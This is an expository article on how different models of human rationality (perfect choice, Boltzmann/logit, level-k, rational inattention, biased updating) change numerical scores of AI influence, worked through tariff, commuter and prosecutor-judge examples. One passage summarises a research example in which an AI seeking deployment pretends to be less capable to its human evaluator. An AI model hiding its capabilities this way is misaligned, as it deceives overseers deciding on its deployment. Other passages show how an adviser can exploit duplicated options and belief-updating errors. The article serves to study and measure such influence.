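# How the assumed model of human rationality changes measured AI influence

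## Where a model of the person enters a measure of influence

A measure of AI influence is a number for how much an AI system changes what a person does. Researchers want such numbers to tell a persuasive chatbot from a harmless one, and to notice when people are losing control of their own affairs to a system that only gives them advice. Computing one requires a description of the AI and an assumption about the person, called a response model, which gives the probability of each choice the person could make in response to each thing the AI might do. Game theorists and computer scientists use several response models, which differ in how rational they take people to be, and the same AI in the same situation can get a high score under one and a low score under another. Few studies compare these models on a single measure of AI influence. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields,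 namely game theory, the theory of persuasion, and reward learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from the person's behaviour.

### Dahl's two probabilities

The idea behind most influence scores is older than the AI literature. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), measured the power of one party, A, over another, B, by how far A can bring B to act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply. A policeman who waves the same traffic off its usual course does. Dahl turned this into a subtraction:

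M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M, Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, is 0.98. M is zero when the act makes no difference and negative when it backfires. For example, a father's request has a negative M if his son would have stayed at home but goes swimming whenever he is asked to mow the lawn. M does not depend on A's intentions.

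*Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophical chapter on power and AI, takes over Dahl's condition and adds an indirect route: Alice can move Bob by showing him evidence that changes his beliefs and desires. An AI adviser works mostly by that route. With the AI in A's place, the influence score becomes

influence = P(choice | the AI's action) − P(choice | baseline)

where the baseline is what happens if the AI does nothing, or acts in some stated default way.

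The two terms cannot both be observed, because nobody can watch Jones live through the same holiday once threatened and once not. Dahl supposed the two figures, which amounts to using an informal response model. He warned that his formal definition presupposes observations that researchers often cannot make. He met this difficulty in a study of the United States Senate, in which he and two colleagues wanted to rank 34 senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. A roll call records only votes for and against, so it does not show the baseline, which is what the Senate does when a given senator stays out of the matter. They instead compared the bills each senator favoured with the bills he opposed. Dahl called the flaw in this method "the problem of the chameleon": a senator who guesses which way the chamber will go, and votes with it, is measured as powerful without having moved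 anyone. A recommendation engine that predicts what people were about to buy anyway can appear influential in the same way.

A randomised trial does better because it gives the AI's message to one group and withholds it from another. The evaluator can then observe both probabilities, with and without the message, as averages over people. For any message the trial did not test, the evaluator must again rely on a response model.

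The choice of baseline is a separate modelling choice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser whose user does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done unaided. Oberman measures the adviser's power by how far it can push behaviour away from that unaided default, and describes Dahl's definition as the same idea in prose. One could in principle observe the default when the adviser is deployed. But people who rely on directions for a year may no longer be able to find their way alone, and Oberman concedes that the index still compares them with how they navigated before.

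### Four scores

In an invented example, a household is choosing between a fixed and a variable electricity tariff, and an AI assistant can either recommend the fixed one or say nothing. The household takes the fixed tariff with probability 0.8 if the assistant recommends it and 0.3 if the assistant says nothing. Dahl's score is the difference between these probabilities, 0.5.

Another score is channel capacity, which treats the AI's action as a signal and the person's choice as what arrives at the far end:

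C = the maximum, over all ways the AI could mix its actions, of I(AI's action; person's choice)

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For the household, the capacity C is about 0.19 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for a choice between two options. If the two probabilities were 0.5 and 0 instead, their difference would still be 0.5, but capacity would rise to about 0.32 bits, because anyone who saw the household pick the fixed tariff could then be certain that the AI spoke.

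AI research usually measures the channel in the other direction, from the person's actions to future states of the world, and calls this measure empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that the maximum in that formula scores a situation and does not predict what the human will do. Empowerment therefore needs no response model of the person it scores. When influence is measured from the AI to the person, the person is the channel, so a response model has to supply all of the channel's probabilities.

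Capacity also doesn't measure the direction of influence. If each recommendation reliably made the household do the opposite, Dahl's score would be −1, but capacity would be a full bit.

The AI's payoff gain is its expected payoff from acting minus its expected payoff at the baseline. If the assistant earns 10 whenever the household takes the fixed tariff, and making the recommendation lowers its payoff by 1, the gain is (0.8 × 10 − 1) − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The gain depends on the AI's stake as well as on the person. An assistant that earns nothing whichever tariff the household takes gains nothing, however much it influences that choice, so the payoff gain is a better measure of an AI's incentive to influence people than of how much they change.

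Retained power measures how many different goals the person can still reach, and how reliably, given the AI's behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines it so that someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, and a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The response model has to cover more cases here, because it must specify how the person would behave under every goal they might have held, including goals they do not hold.

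Retained power can fall while behaviour stays exactly as it was. Oberman has an example of an adviser that always recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The probability difference is zero. Yet if the person follows advice with probability 0.4, the value they could guarantee themselves against a hostile adviser has dropped from 1 to 0.6 per round, and they could not resist if the kindness stopped. (Oberman's guarantee is a worst-case relative of retained power and a different formula.)

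Heitzig and Potham also prove that the response model can change which of two scores is larger, retained power or empowerment. With a perfectly rational human and a simple set of goals, retained power is at least as large as empowerment. If the human is only boundedly rational, this inequality can fail. For example, if a person can press any of four buttons and each produces a different outcome, empowerment is 2 bits regardless of who presses them. Retained power, on the measure's simplest setting, is 2 bits for a person who always presses the right button and 0 bits for a person who presses at random.

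### Forming beliefs and choosing on them

A response model has two parts, and it pays to keep them separate. After the AI's action a, the person holds some belief b(s | a) about the state of the world s. That belief gives each option c an expected value,

V(c | a) = Σₛ b(s | a) · u(c, s)

where u(c, s) is what option c is worth to the person in state s. The person then chooses on the basis of those values. People can go wrong at either stage.

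A perfectly rational person makes no errors in updating beliefs or in choosing. They update by Bayes' rule, so that b(s | a) is proportional to P(s) · P(a | s), and they always take an option with the highest V. To apply the rule, the person needs P(a | s), the probability that the AI would act this way in each state. The response model therefore already includes the person's assumptions about how the AI behaves.

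Boltzmann rationality keeps the values and loosens the choice:

P(c | a) = exp(β · V(c | a)) / Σ_c′ exp(β · V(c′ | a))

The rationality parameter β, which game theorists usually write λ, sets how sharply choices follow value. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person approaches perfect choice. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) point out in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* that multiplying all the values in this formula by a constant changes the predicted choices, although adding a constant does not. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only if the units of value are known. With β = 1 and an advantage of one euro, the better option gets 73 per cent of the choices. If the same advantage is written as 100 cents and β stays at 1, the better option gets practically all of them.

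The Boltzmann rule is the best-known member of a wider class, quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the standard construction, which adds random noise to each payoff. The person takes the option with the largest V(c | a) + noise, and if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Boltzmann formula. In a quantal response equilibrium, all the players choose in this noisy way and each has correct beliefs about the noise in the others' choices. A later primer by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), describes this approach as smoothing the sharp best responses of standard theory.

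Level-k reasoning puts the error in the beliefs. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, which for Wright and Leyton-Brown is to pick at random. A level-k player responds to the others as if they were all level k−1:

choice at level k = the option with the highest expected value if everyone else plays at level k−1

A level-2 person can choose flawlessly given a mistaken belief about what the AI is doing, whereas in equilibrium that belief would be correct. Hybrid models include the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, and quantal level-k, in which players reason a limited number of steps and also choose noisily.

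Even if the choice probabilities come out the same, it matters which stage the error is in once the AI does something new. Suppose the fixed tariff is worth 1 to a household if prices rise and −1 if they fall, while the variable tariff is worth 0. After the recommendation, one household thinks a rise is 90 per cent likely and chooses with β = 1.73. Another thinks it is 70 per cent likely but chooses more sharply, with β = 3.47. Both take the fixed tariff with probability 0.8, so counting their past choices would not distinguish them. If the assistant now produces proof that prices will rise, the first household takes the fixed tariff with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.97.

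*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) offers a notation that makes these assumptions explicit. Its causal games are diagrams in which arrows show what affects what, and some of the nodes are decisions and payoffs. Each decision has a "rationality relation", which lists the decision rules an agent might adopt given the rest of the game. These are usually best responses, the rules with the highest expected payoff given everyone else's, but the paper notes that the relation could also describe agents who randomise every decision or minimise their own utility.

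To compute an influence score, one sets the AI's decision to the action of interest, then to the baseline, and compares the person's choices while holding fixed the assumed relation between the AI's decision and those choices. One then repeats the comparison with a different relation. When a perfectly rational person is indifferent between options, best response permits several rules, so the score is a range unless one adds a tie-break. With the Boltzmann formula, the score is always a single value.

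*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) includes replacing a rationality relation among its basic interventions on a game. It also tracks which agents know of a change before they choose a policy. If the assistant quietly moves the fixed tariff to the top of the list, a household may take the first option it sees, but it may scroll down if it knows about the reordering. An evaluator has to specify whether the household knows.

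### Whose model of the person

The figure of 0.8 for the household could be a researcher's estimate for scoring the assistant, the assistant's own estimate for planning what to recommend, or the rate at which real households take the tariff. These three are easy to confuse, and they may differ.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the same family of diagrams so that each agent can have its own, possibly mistaken, version of the game. In the paper's running example, a human is deciding whether to deploy an AI that wants to be deployed. The human can see how capable the AI is, and will deploy it only if it reports its capability honestly. The AI wrongly believes that the human cannot see its capability and is screening out dangerous systems, so a highly capable AI pretends to be weak. Dahl's subtraction, with an honest report as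 the baseline, gives this act a score of +1 in the AI's model of the human, where pretending raises the probability of deployment from 0 to 1. With the human as the example describes them, pretending lowers the probability from 1 to 0, so the score is −1.

A response model is misspecified when it differs in form or parameters from the person's real behaviour. The effects depend on whether the evaluator or the AI uses the faulty model. An evaluator who underestimates how readily people follow advice will report too little influence, but the report alone does not affect those people. An AI that makes the same mistake will choose different actions, which changes its actual influence.

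Sometimes the AI is itself the evaluator. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a robot computes people's power from its own model of them and then acts to raise it. The robot keeps two estimates of each person's chance of reaching a goal. It uses the estimate it assumes the person holds to predict their behaviour, and its own estimate to compute their power. For the first estimate, it assumes that people expect it to take the worst action its past commitments still allow. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not for realism. Ruiz-Serra and Heitzig's later bounds on a related power measure come with the caveat that they hold for the modelled human, and for the actual one only as far as the model is accurate.

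## Perfect choice against noisy choice

A choice between two options is enough to separate perfect rationality from the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a commuter values the train 1 unit more than the bus, and an AI travel assistant can narrow that gap by arranging a discount on the bus fare. The discount changes what the bus is worth to the commuter, who knows all about it, so beliefs play no part yet. (Influence by messages works through beliefs and needs more machinery.) For two options the Boltzmann rule reduces to

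P(bus) = σ(−β × gap), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and the gap is the train's lead over the bus. The influence score is Dahl's difference, P(bus) with the discount minus P(bus) without it. The commuter is invented, and the figures are arithmetic, not data.

### A small discount and a large one

A small discount cuts the train's lead from 1 to 0.2. A perfectly rational commuter still takes the train every day, so the score is 0. A Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 takes the bus 45 per cent of the time instead of 27 per cent, so the score is 0.18. With β = 5, the bus's share rises from under 1 per cent to 27 per cent, and the score is 0.26.

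A larger discount puts the bus ahead by 0.5, so the perfectly rational commuter now switches completely and the score is 1. The Boltzmann scores are 0.35 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 5.

| β | P(bus) without discount | Score if the train still leads by 0.2 | Score if the bus leads by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
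| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Perfect rationality | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If real commuters choose noisily, an evaluator who assumes perfect rationality will understate the effect of the small discount and overstate the effect of the large one. Assuming perfect rationality makes people look hard to influence only when the influence is too weak to change which option is best. Whenever the influence does change the best option, the assumption gives the highest possible score.

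The perfect chooser's score is also fragile near the switching point. Suppose the discount really leaves the train 0.05 ahead, but the evaluator estimates that it leaves the bus 0.05 ahead. Under perfect rationality, this error of 0.1 changes the score from 0 to 1. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it changes the score by 0.025. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the same fragility when a leader adds rewards to steer a follower, as when a network's defender plants decoy machines to draw in an attacker. Plans built for a perfect follower can go wrong if the follower breaks ties in an unexpected way, if the leader slightly misjudges the follower's rewards, or if the follower sometimes picks a worse option. The second problem arises because a small change in the rewards can make a perfect follower's response jump.

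### Small pushes

When the push is small compared with the gap, the Boltzmann score has a simple approximate form. Let p be the baseline probability of taking the bus, and let the discount narrow the gap by a small amount δ. The quantity inside σ then rises by βδ. Since the slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ),

influence ≈ β × δ × p(1 − p)

The rationality parameter enters this expression twice. A higher β makes each unit of value count for more, which raises influence. But it also makes the commuter surer of the train, which drives p towards zero and shrinks p(1 − p). To see which effect wins, write x = β × gap. The expression becomes

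influence ≈ (δ / gap) × x σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

The approximate score peaks where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives x tanh(x/2) = 1, or x ≈ 1.54. At that point the commuter takes the bus about 18 per cent of the time. For a gap of 1 and a discount of 0.1, the approximate score is 0.020 at β = 1, peaks at 0.022 at β = 1.54, and falls to 0.003 by β = 5.

So influence is not monotone in rationality, even though the commuter's own welfare is. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that a Boltzmann agent's actual expected return never falls as β rises, in any finite decision problem with discounting. A more rational commuter does at least as well as a less rational one, but may be easier or harder to nudge, depending on where their β values lie relative to the value at which influence peaks.

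Influence peaks at some value of β whenever the same option is ahead before and after the push. This includes a commuter who already prefers the bus and gets a discount on it, because p(1 − p) is the same whichever option leads. The peak disappears if the push starts from a tie, ends in a tie or changes which option is best. If the bus and the train start tied, p is one half and influence is about βδ/4, which grows with β while the approximation holds. If the discount moves the bus from behind to ahead, the exact score also grows with β, as the last column of the table shows. A larger push moves the peak. The discount that leaves the train 0.2 ahead has its greatest effect near β = 3.

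The same S-shaped curve applies to choices among several options. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter for transport planners, describes a traveller choosing between driving alone, sharing a ride and public transport. In its example, making driving 1.5 units more attractive adds 33 percentage points to driving's share if that share starts at 21 per cent, but only 12 points if it starts at 84 per cent. An evaluator who tests an AI on people who have nearly made up their minds should therefore expect low influence scores, even if the same AI would sway many undecided people.

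### The same example in bits

Channel capacity needs the AI to have at least two actions. Suppose the assistant can discount either the bus or the train, and whichever one it favours ends up ahead by d. The commuter follows the discount with probability σ(βd) and goes against it otherwise, and the error rate is the same in both directions. For a channel of this kind the best the AI can do is to use its two actions equally often, and the capacity is

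C = 1 − H(σ(βd)), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is about 0.16 bits at βd = 1, 0.47 bits at βd = 2 and 0.94 bits at βd = 5. For a perfectly rational commuter, it is a full bit for any d above zero.

As influence weakens, capacity falls proportionally more than the difference in probabilities does. Halving βd from 1 to 0.5 roughly halves the difference between the two bus probabilities, from 0.46 to 0.24, but reduces capacity to roughly a quarter of its value, from 0.16 to 0.04 bits.

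In this version capacity keeps rising with β, because the assistant can make either option the better one. If it can only choose between no discount and the small discount that leaves the train 0.2 ahead, capacity again rises and then falls. It is about 0.03 bits at β = 1, 0.13 at β = 5, 0.07 at β = 10, and zero for a perfect chooser. Whether capacity is higher with a more rational person therefore depends on what the AI can change.

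### Where the logit rule comes from

Economists call the Boltzmann rule the logit. They can derive it in several ways that give the same formula but interpret the noise differently, and the meaning of an influence score depends on that interpretation.

One derivation is random utility, which, as described earlier, adds noise to each option's value. The noise can represent randomness in the person's choice or gaps in the observer's knowledge. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce took individual choice to be inherently random. The economist Daniel McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot see. Writing about this work in Access Magazine, McFadden describes tastes that vary across people,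 with a tipping point at which some of them switch.

A score of 0.18 for the small discount can then mean two things. If the noise is inside each commuter, everyone becomes somewhat more likely to take the bus, and each commuter makes an average of 1.8 extra bus trips over ten journeys. If the noise stands for fixed differences in taste, the AI has complete influence over 18 per cent of commuters, who switch on all ten journeys, and no influence over the rest. The average is still 1.8 extra trips, but in this case every commuter is perfectly rational, and the Boltzmann rule describes only the group's choices.

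The Gumbel noise that turns random utility into the logit follows a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The standard deviation of the noise on each option is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 it is larger than the train's lead. The textbook reason for using Gumbel noise is mostly convenience. TFResource notes that it resembles the normal distribution and leads to a formula one can write down. Normal noise with the same variance would give the small discount a score of 0.17 at β = 1 and 0.29 at β = 5, where the logit gives 0.18 and 0.26. With two options, the exact shape of the curve matters much less than the value of β.

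Luce's derivation assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on what other options are available. Pitis strengthens this so that the ratio depends only on the difference in value between the two options. Let ψ(d) be the ratio for two options whose values differ by d. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between successive options. If better options must also be more likely, only an exponential function satisfies this equation, which gives the Boltzmann rule. The argument needs the third option because with only two, any increasing function of the difference will do. Pitis also offers the conditions as a standard for how an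 artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe how people choose.

Rational inattention gives the noise a cause. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who does not know exactly what each option is worth and can find out at a price. The person decides how much to learn and about what, then picks the option that looks best. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, which one can think of as the number of yes-or-no questions the person has to ask. Writing κ for the cost per unit of information, they show that the best strategy gives

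P(option i) = wᵢ exp(vᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(vⱼ/κ)

Here vᵢ is the option's true value, and the weight wᵢ is the probability of choosing it before learning anything about the case at hand. If the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/κ. If information is free, the person always takes the best option.

An AI can influence such a person by changing the weights as well as by changing what the options are worth. Suppose the commuter's inclination towards the bus, before looking into the matter, rises from 5 times in 10 to 7 in 10. At β = 1 the bus's share rises from 27 to 46 per cent, as much as if the bus had improved by 0.85 units. At β = 5 it rises by less than one percentage point, because a commuter who can check easily relies little on that initial inclination. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that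 some weights may be zero, meaning that the person has dropped those options from consideration. A discount on a bus that the commuter never considers would have no effect unless it changed the commuter's expectations, but the plain Boltzmann rule would always give the discount a positive score.

The AI might also change how much effort it takes to use information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets this effort vary with circumstances, because clearly organised information takes little effort to use. Suppose the travel assistant lays out times and fares so well that β goes from 1 to 5. Neither option's value has changed, but the bus's share drops from 27 per cent to under 1 per cent, a score of −0.26. An evaluator who treats β as a fixed trait of the commuter would miss this influence.

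Adding an option can have opposite effects under the two theories. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a gamble pays 0 in one state of the world and 1 in the other, while a safe option pays one half in both. A person who thinks the first state very likely takes the safe option without checking. Adding a second gamble, with a large gain in the first state and an equally large loss in the second, makes it worth checking which state holds. A person who discovers that it is the second state will then take the original gamble, which they would previously have ignored. No random utility model allows a new option to make an old one more popular, so an evaluator using such a model would conclude that adding the second gamble cannot have steered anyone towards the first.

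AI researchers encountered the formula mainly through reward learning, where they have justified it in similar terms. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a derivation by Ortega and Braun in which an agent starts out indifferent and has a limited budget, set by β, for investigating which actions are good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this justification alongside Luce's axiom and a maximum-entropy argument, in which the formula gives the distribution that fits certain features of observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible, but it urges researchers to look for richer models. Pitis takes the agreement of so many derivations to show that the Boltzmann form is structurally important. The agreement is weaker evidence about people, since each derivation begins with an assumption about them that may be false.

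### β and the units of value

None of these arguments establishes what β should be, and choices alone cannot determine it. A commuter who takes the bus 27 per cent of the time could have a gap of 1 with β = 1, or 0.2 with β = 5, and more data on the same choice would not distinguish the two. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, writes that analysts commonly set the parameter to 1 and let the estimated values absorb it, but warns that it still exists and matters when one applies the model in a specific context. Pitis calls any claim about the right setting "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". Changing the units does not affect the result that influence peaks where β × gap is about 1.54, because that result depends only on the product.

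In practice a known push can supply the scale. If a discount of €2 raises the bus's share from 27 to 45 per cent, then €2 is worth 0.8 in units where β = 1. A discount of €4 should be worth 1.6 and bring the share to about 65 per cent, provided that value is proportional to money over that range. (Fitting β to records of ordinary behaviour raises harder problems.)

It is less clear whether the result carries over to a more important decision. In Matějka and McKay's main model, multiplying all the stakes by ten has the same effect as making information ten times easier to get: the person gathers more of it and makes fewer mistakes. But if the person has a fixed amount of attention for each decision, they cannot gather more information when more is at stake. Both versions yield the same formula within a single decision problem, but they give different predictions when an evaluator uses influence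 measured on small purchases to predict influence on, say, a mortgage.

### Three copies of the bus

Luce's starting condition causes a problem that the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a discount has made the bus and the train equally good, so the commuter takes each half the time. The assistant then lists the same bus three times under different ticket names. Under the Boltzmann rule, these listings and the train count as four equal options with a 25 per cent chance each, so the bus's share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. An evaluator using Dahl's subtraction would credit the assistant with an influence of 0.25, although the commuter still has the same two ways of getting to work.

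Changing β does not help here, because β cancels when all the values are equal. In the formula, listing an option n times has the same effect as raising its value by ln(n)/β. At β = 1, listing an option three times is equivalent to adding 1.10 units to its value, which is more than the train's original lead. Without any discount, the formula therefore predicts that listing the bus three times would make it the commuter's usual choice, at 52 per cent. A perfectly rational commuter who preferred the train would still take it, however many times the bus was listed.

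Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction on people in *LESS is More*. They showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a path around it. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent of those who chose between them went left. A different group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann rule predicted that the left path's share would fall to 23 per cent, but it fell only to 41 per cent. The predicted influence towards the right was therefore about 0.25, and the observed influence was about 0.07. The gap between the Boltzmann prediction and the result was statistically significant, but with only 37 people in the second group, the observed influence could be chance. Bobu and colleagues also say that the choices were simplistic.

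Duplicates are likely to matter when an AI system generates the options. Pitis gives the example of ten paraphrases of one reply and a single different reply, all equally good. The Boltzmann rule puts 91 per cent of the probability on the paraphrases. The chooser in this example is a language model, but the arithmetic is the same for a person picking from a list of suggested replies.

Copies may sometimes have a real effect, however. In the rational inattention model, people treat options as one if they already know them to be equivalent. Matějka and McKay consider a train of known quality and two buses, each equally likely to be fast or slow. If the traveller knows that both buses run at the same speed, he takes a bus half the time. If he knows that exactly one of them is fast, he never takes the train, since one of the buses is sure to be faster. By this reasoning, three ticket names would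 give the assistant no influence over a commuter who knows they all refer to the same bus, but might give it some over a commuter who thinks they are three different services.

The usual repair is a nested choice model. The analyst groups similar options into nests, and the person first chooses a nest and then an option within it. As Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, sets it out for a red bus and a blue bus, the value of a nest is the expected value of its best member, which for identical buses is the value of one bus plus a small bonus for variety. With three copies of the bus and an equally good train, the predicted share is

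P(bus) = 3^r / (1 + 3^r)

where r is the ratio of the rationality parameter between nests to the one within the bus nest. If r is 1, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule and the bus gets 75 per cent. At r = ½ it gets 63 per cent, and as r approaches zero the copies stop mattering and it gets 50. So the influence score for the same trick with the listings can be anything from 0 to 0.25, depending on r. An r of about 0.24 would reproduce the shares in the experiment with the grid, but there is no reason to expect the same figure for bus tickets.

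Bobu and colleagues propose a different fix, which divides each option's weight by how many similar options surround it. This removes the hard boundaries between nests, but someone still has to decide which features make two options similar and how close they have to be. When they pooled demonstrations from twelve people teaching a robot arm, their method also gave less consistent inferences than the Boltzmann rule.

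Both repairs require the evaluator to decide in advance which options the person will regard as the same. Planners can manage this for buses and trains, which change slowly and for which they have plenty of data. But an AI can write new options for every user, so the evaluator may have to measure how people respond to added copies before saying how much influence the copies have.

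## Influence through information

The travel assistant changed what the bus was worth, but an AI adviser more often influences people by deciding what they learn. Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion. A sender fixes a signalling scheme, which is a rule for choosing a message in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message and then acts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a sender can gain this way from a perfectly rational receiver. Less rational receivers can be easier or harder to influence, depending on how they depart from rationality.

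### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants.

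The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, the 30 who are guilty get a "guilty" report, as do 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge works out that a "guilty" report is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty, how the investigation works and what the prosecutor wants. The prosecutor has to report whatever the investigation finds, so he never lies to her about the result.

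The prosecutor's influence score is 0.60 when the baseline is silence and 0.30 when it is full disclosure. Both baselines are reasonable defaults for an AI adviser.

Bayes' rule sets the limit at 60 per cent. A rational person's beliefs, averaged over all the messages they might receive, must equal their prior belief:

Σₘ P(m) × b(guilty | m) = 0.3

Suppose a fraction q of cases produce messages that lead to conviction. In each of these the judge's belief is at least 0.5, so they contribute at least 0.5q to the sum. Since the whole sum is 0.3, q can be at most 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit by wasting no belief. When the judge acquits she is certain of innocence, and when she convicts she is only just willing to. More generally, for a receiver who acts once an accurate belief would reach some cutoff above the prior,

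highest possible rate = prior / cutoff

where an accurate belief means the one Bayes' rule would give.

For choices that aren't a simple yes or no, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that stays on or above the plot. The curve's height at the receiver's prior belief is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. Persuasion works on the judge because a report of guilt changes her verdict, while a report of innocence only makes her surer of an acquittal she would have given anyway.

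The theory assumes that the sender commits to the scheme and reports its results truthfully. Courts and drug regulators can enforce something like this, but users of an AI assistant usually cannot check what rule it follows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never gains more without this commitment than with it. For a perfectly rational judge, 0.60 therefore remains an upper limit even if her adviser can send any message it likes, though she must then also reason about the adviser's motives.

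### The same case before other judges

The example is simple enough to recompute for judges who are not perfectly rational. A logit judge updates correctly but chooses noisily. If she believes that guilt has probability b, convicting is worth b to her and acquitting is worth 1 − b, so

P(convict) = σ(β(2b − 1))

Two other judges choose the best verdict given their beliefs but update those beliefs incorrectly. One moves halfway from the prior to the accurate belief, so proof of guilt raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.65. The other overreacts by squaring the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the message is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Both rules come from the literature on how people actually update, which *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) brings together. The figures below are calculations for this example, not data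 about judges.

| Judge | Conviction rate with no message | With the scheme built for a rational judge | With the best scheme for this judge | Correct verdicts under that best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Logit, β = 5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Moves halfway | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Squares the likelihood ratio | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The logit judge convicts only half the time when she thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, so the original scheme gives a conviction rate of about 0.30. A report of innocence now also hurts the prosecutor, because it lowers her chance of convicting from 0.12 to under 0.01. The prosecutor gets more convictions by being more honest. If he lets the investigation report "guilty" for only 21 per cent of innocent defendants instead of 43 per cent, her belief in guilt after such a report rises to 0.68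 and she convicts 85 per cent of the time. The overall conviction rate is then 0.38 and the influence score is 0.38 − 0.12 = 0.26, less than half the score under the rational model.

The original scheme fails on the judge who moves only halfway to the accurate belief. A "guilty" report should raise her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, but it raises it only to 0.4, so she acquits everyone. She convicts only when the accurate belief is at least 0.7, so the conviction rate can't exceed 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An evaluator who tested the original scheme on her would record no influence, which is correct for that scheme but badly underestimates what a better-adapted adviser could do.

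The judge who squares the likelihood ratio convicts when the accurate belief in guilt is only about 0.40. The investigation can therefore report "guilty" for 65 per cent of innocent defendants, and she will convict 76 per cent of all defendants. De Clippel and Zhang point out that people overreact in this way when they hear the same evidence from several sources and treat the sources as independent, which raises the likelihood ratio to the power of the number of sources. The squaring judge is equivalent to someone who counts one report twice. Counting it three times would raise the maximum conviction rate to 83 per cent, and counting it ten times would raise it to 94 per cent. De Clippel and Zhang also cite a proof by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that a sender facing this error can get close to the sender's preferred outcome.

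The last column of the table shows whether the prosecutor's influence harms each judge's accuracy. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time. The rational judge is also right 70 per cent of the time under the prosecutor's best scheme, so his information changes many of her verdicts without making them more accurate on average. The halfway judge is right more often than the rational one because her reluctance forces the prosecutor to give her better evidence. The squaring judge would be right more often if she heard nothing from the prosecutor.

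A judge's payoffs can also move the cutoff. Robertson analyses a version of the example in which the judge is loss-averse and loses more from convicting an innocent person than she gains from a correct verdict. If the loss is 4/3 of the gain, she convicts only at a belief of 0.7 or more, even though she updates perfectly. With a prior of 0.3, she behaves exactly like the halfway judge, so nobody could distinguish the two from records of such cases. If 40 per cent of defendants were guilty, the loss-averse judge would still need an accurate belief of 0.7, but the halfway judge would need only 0.6.

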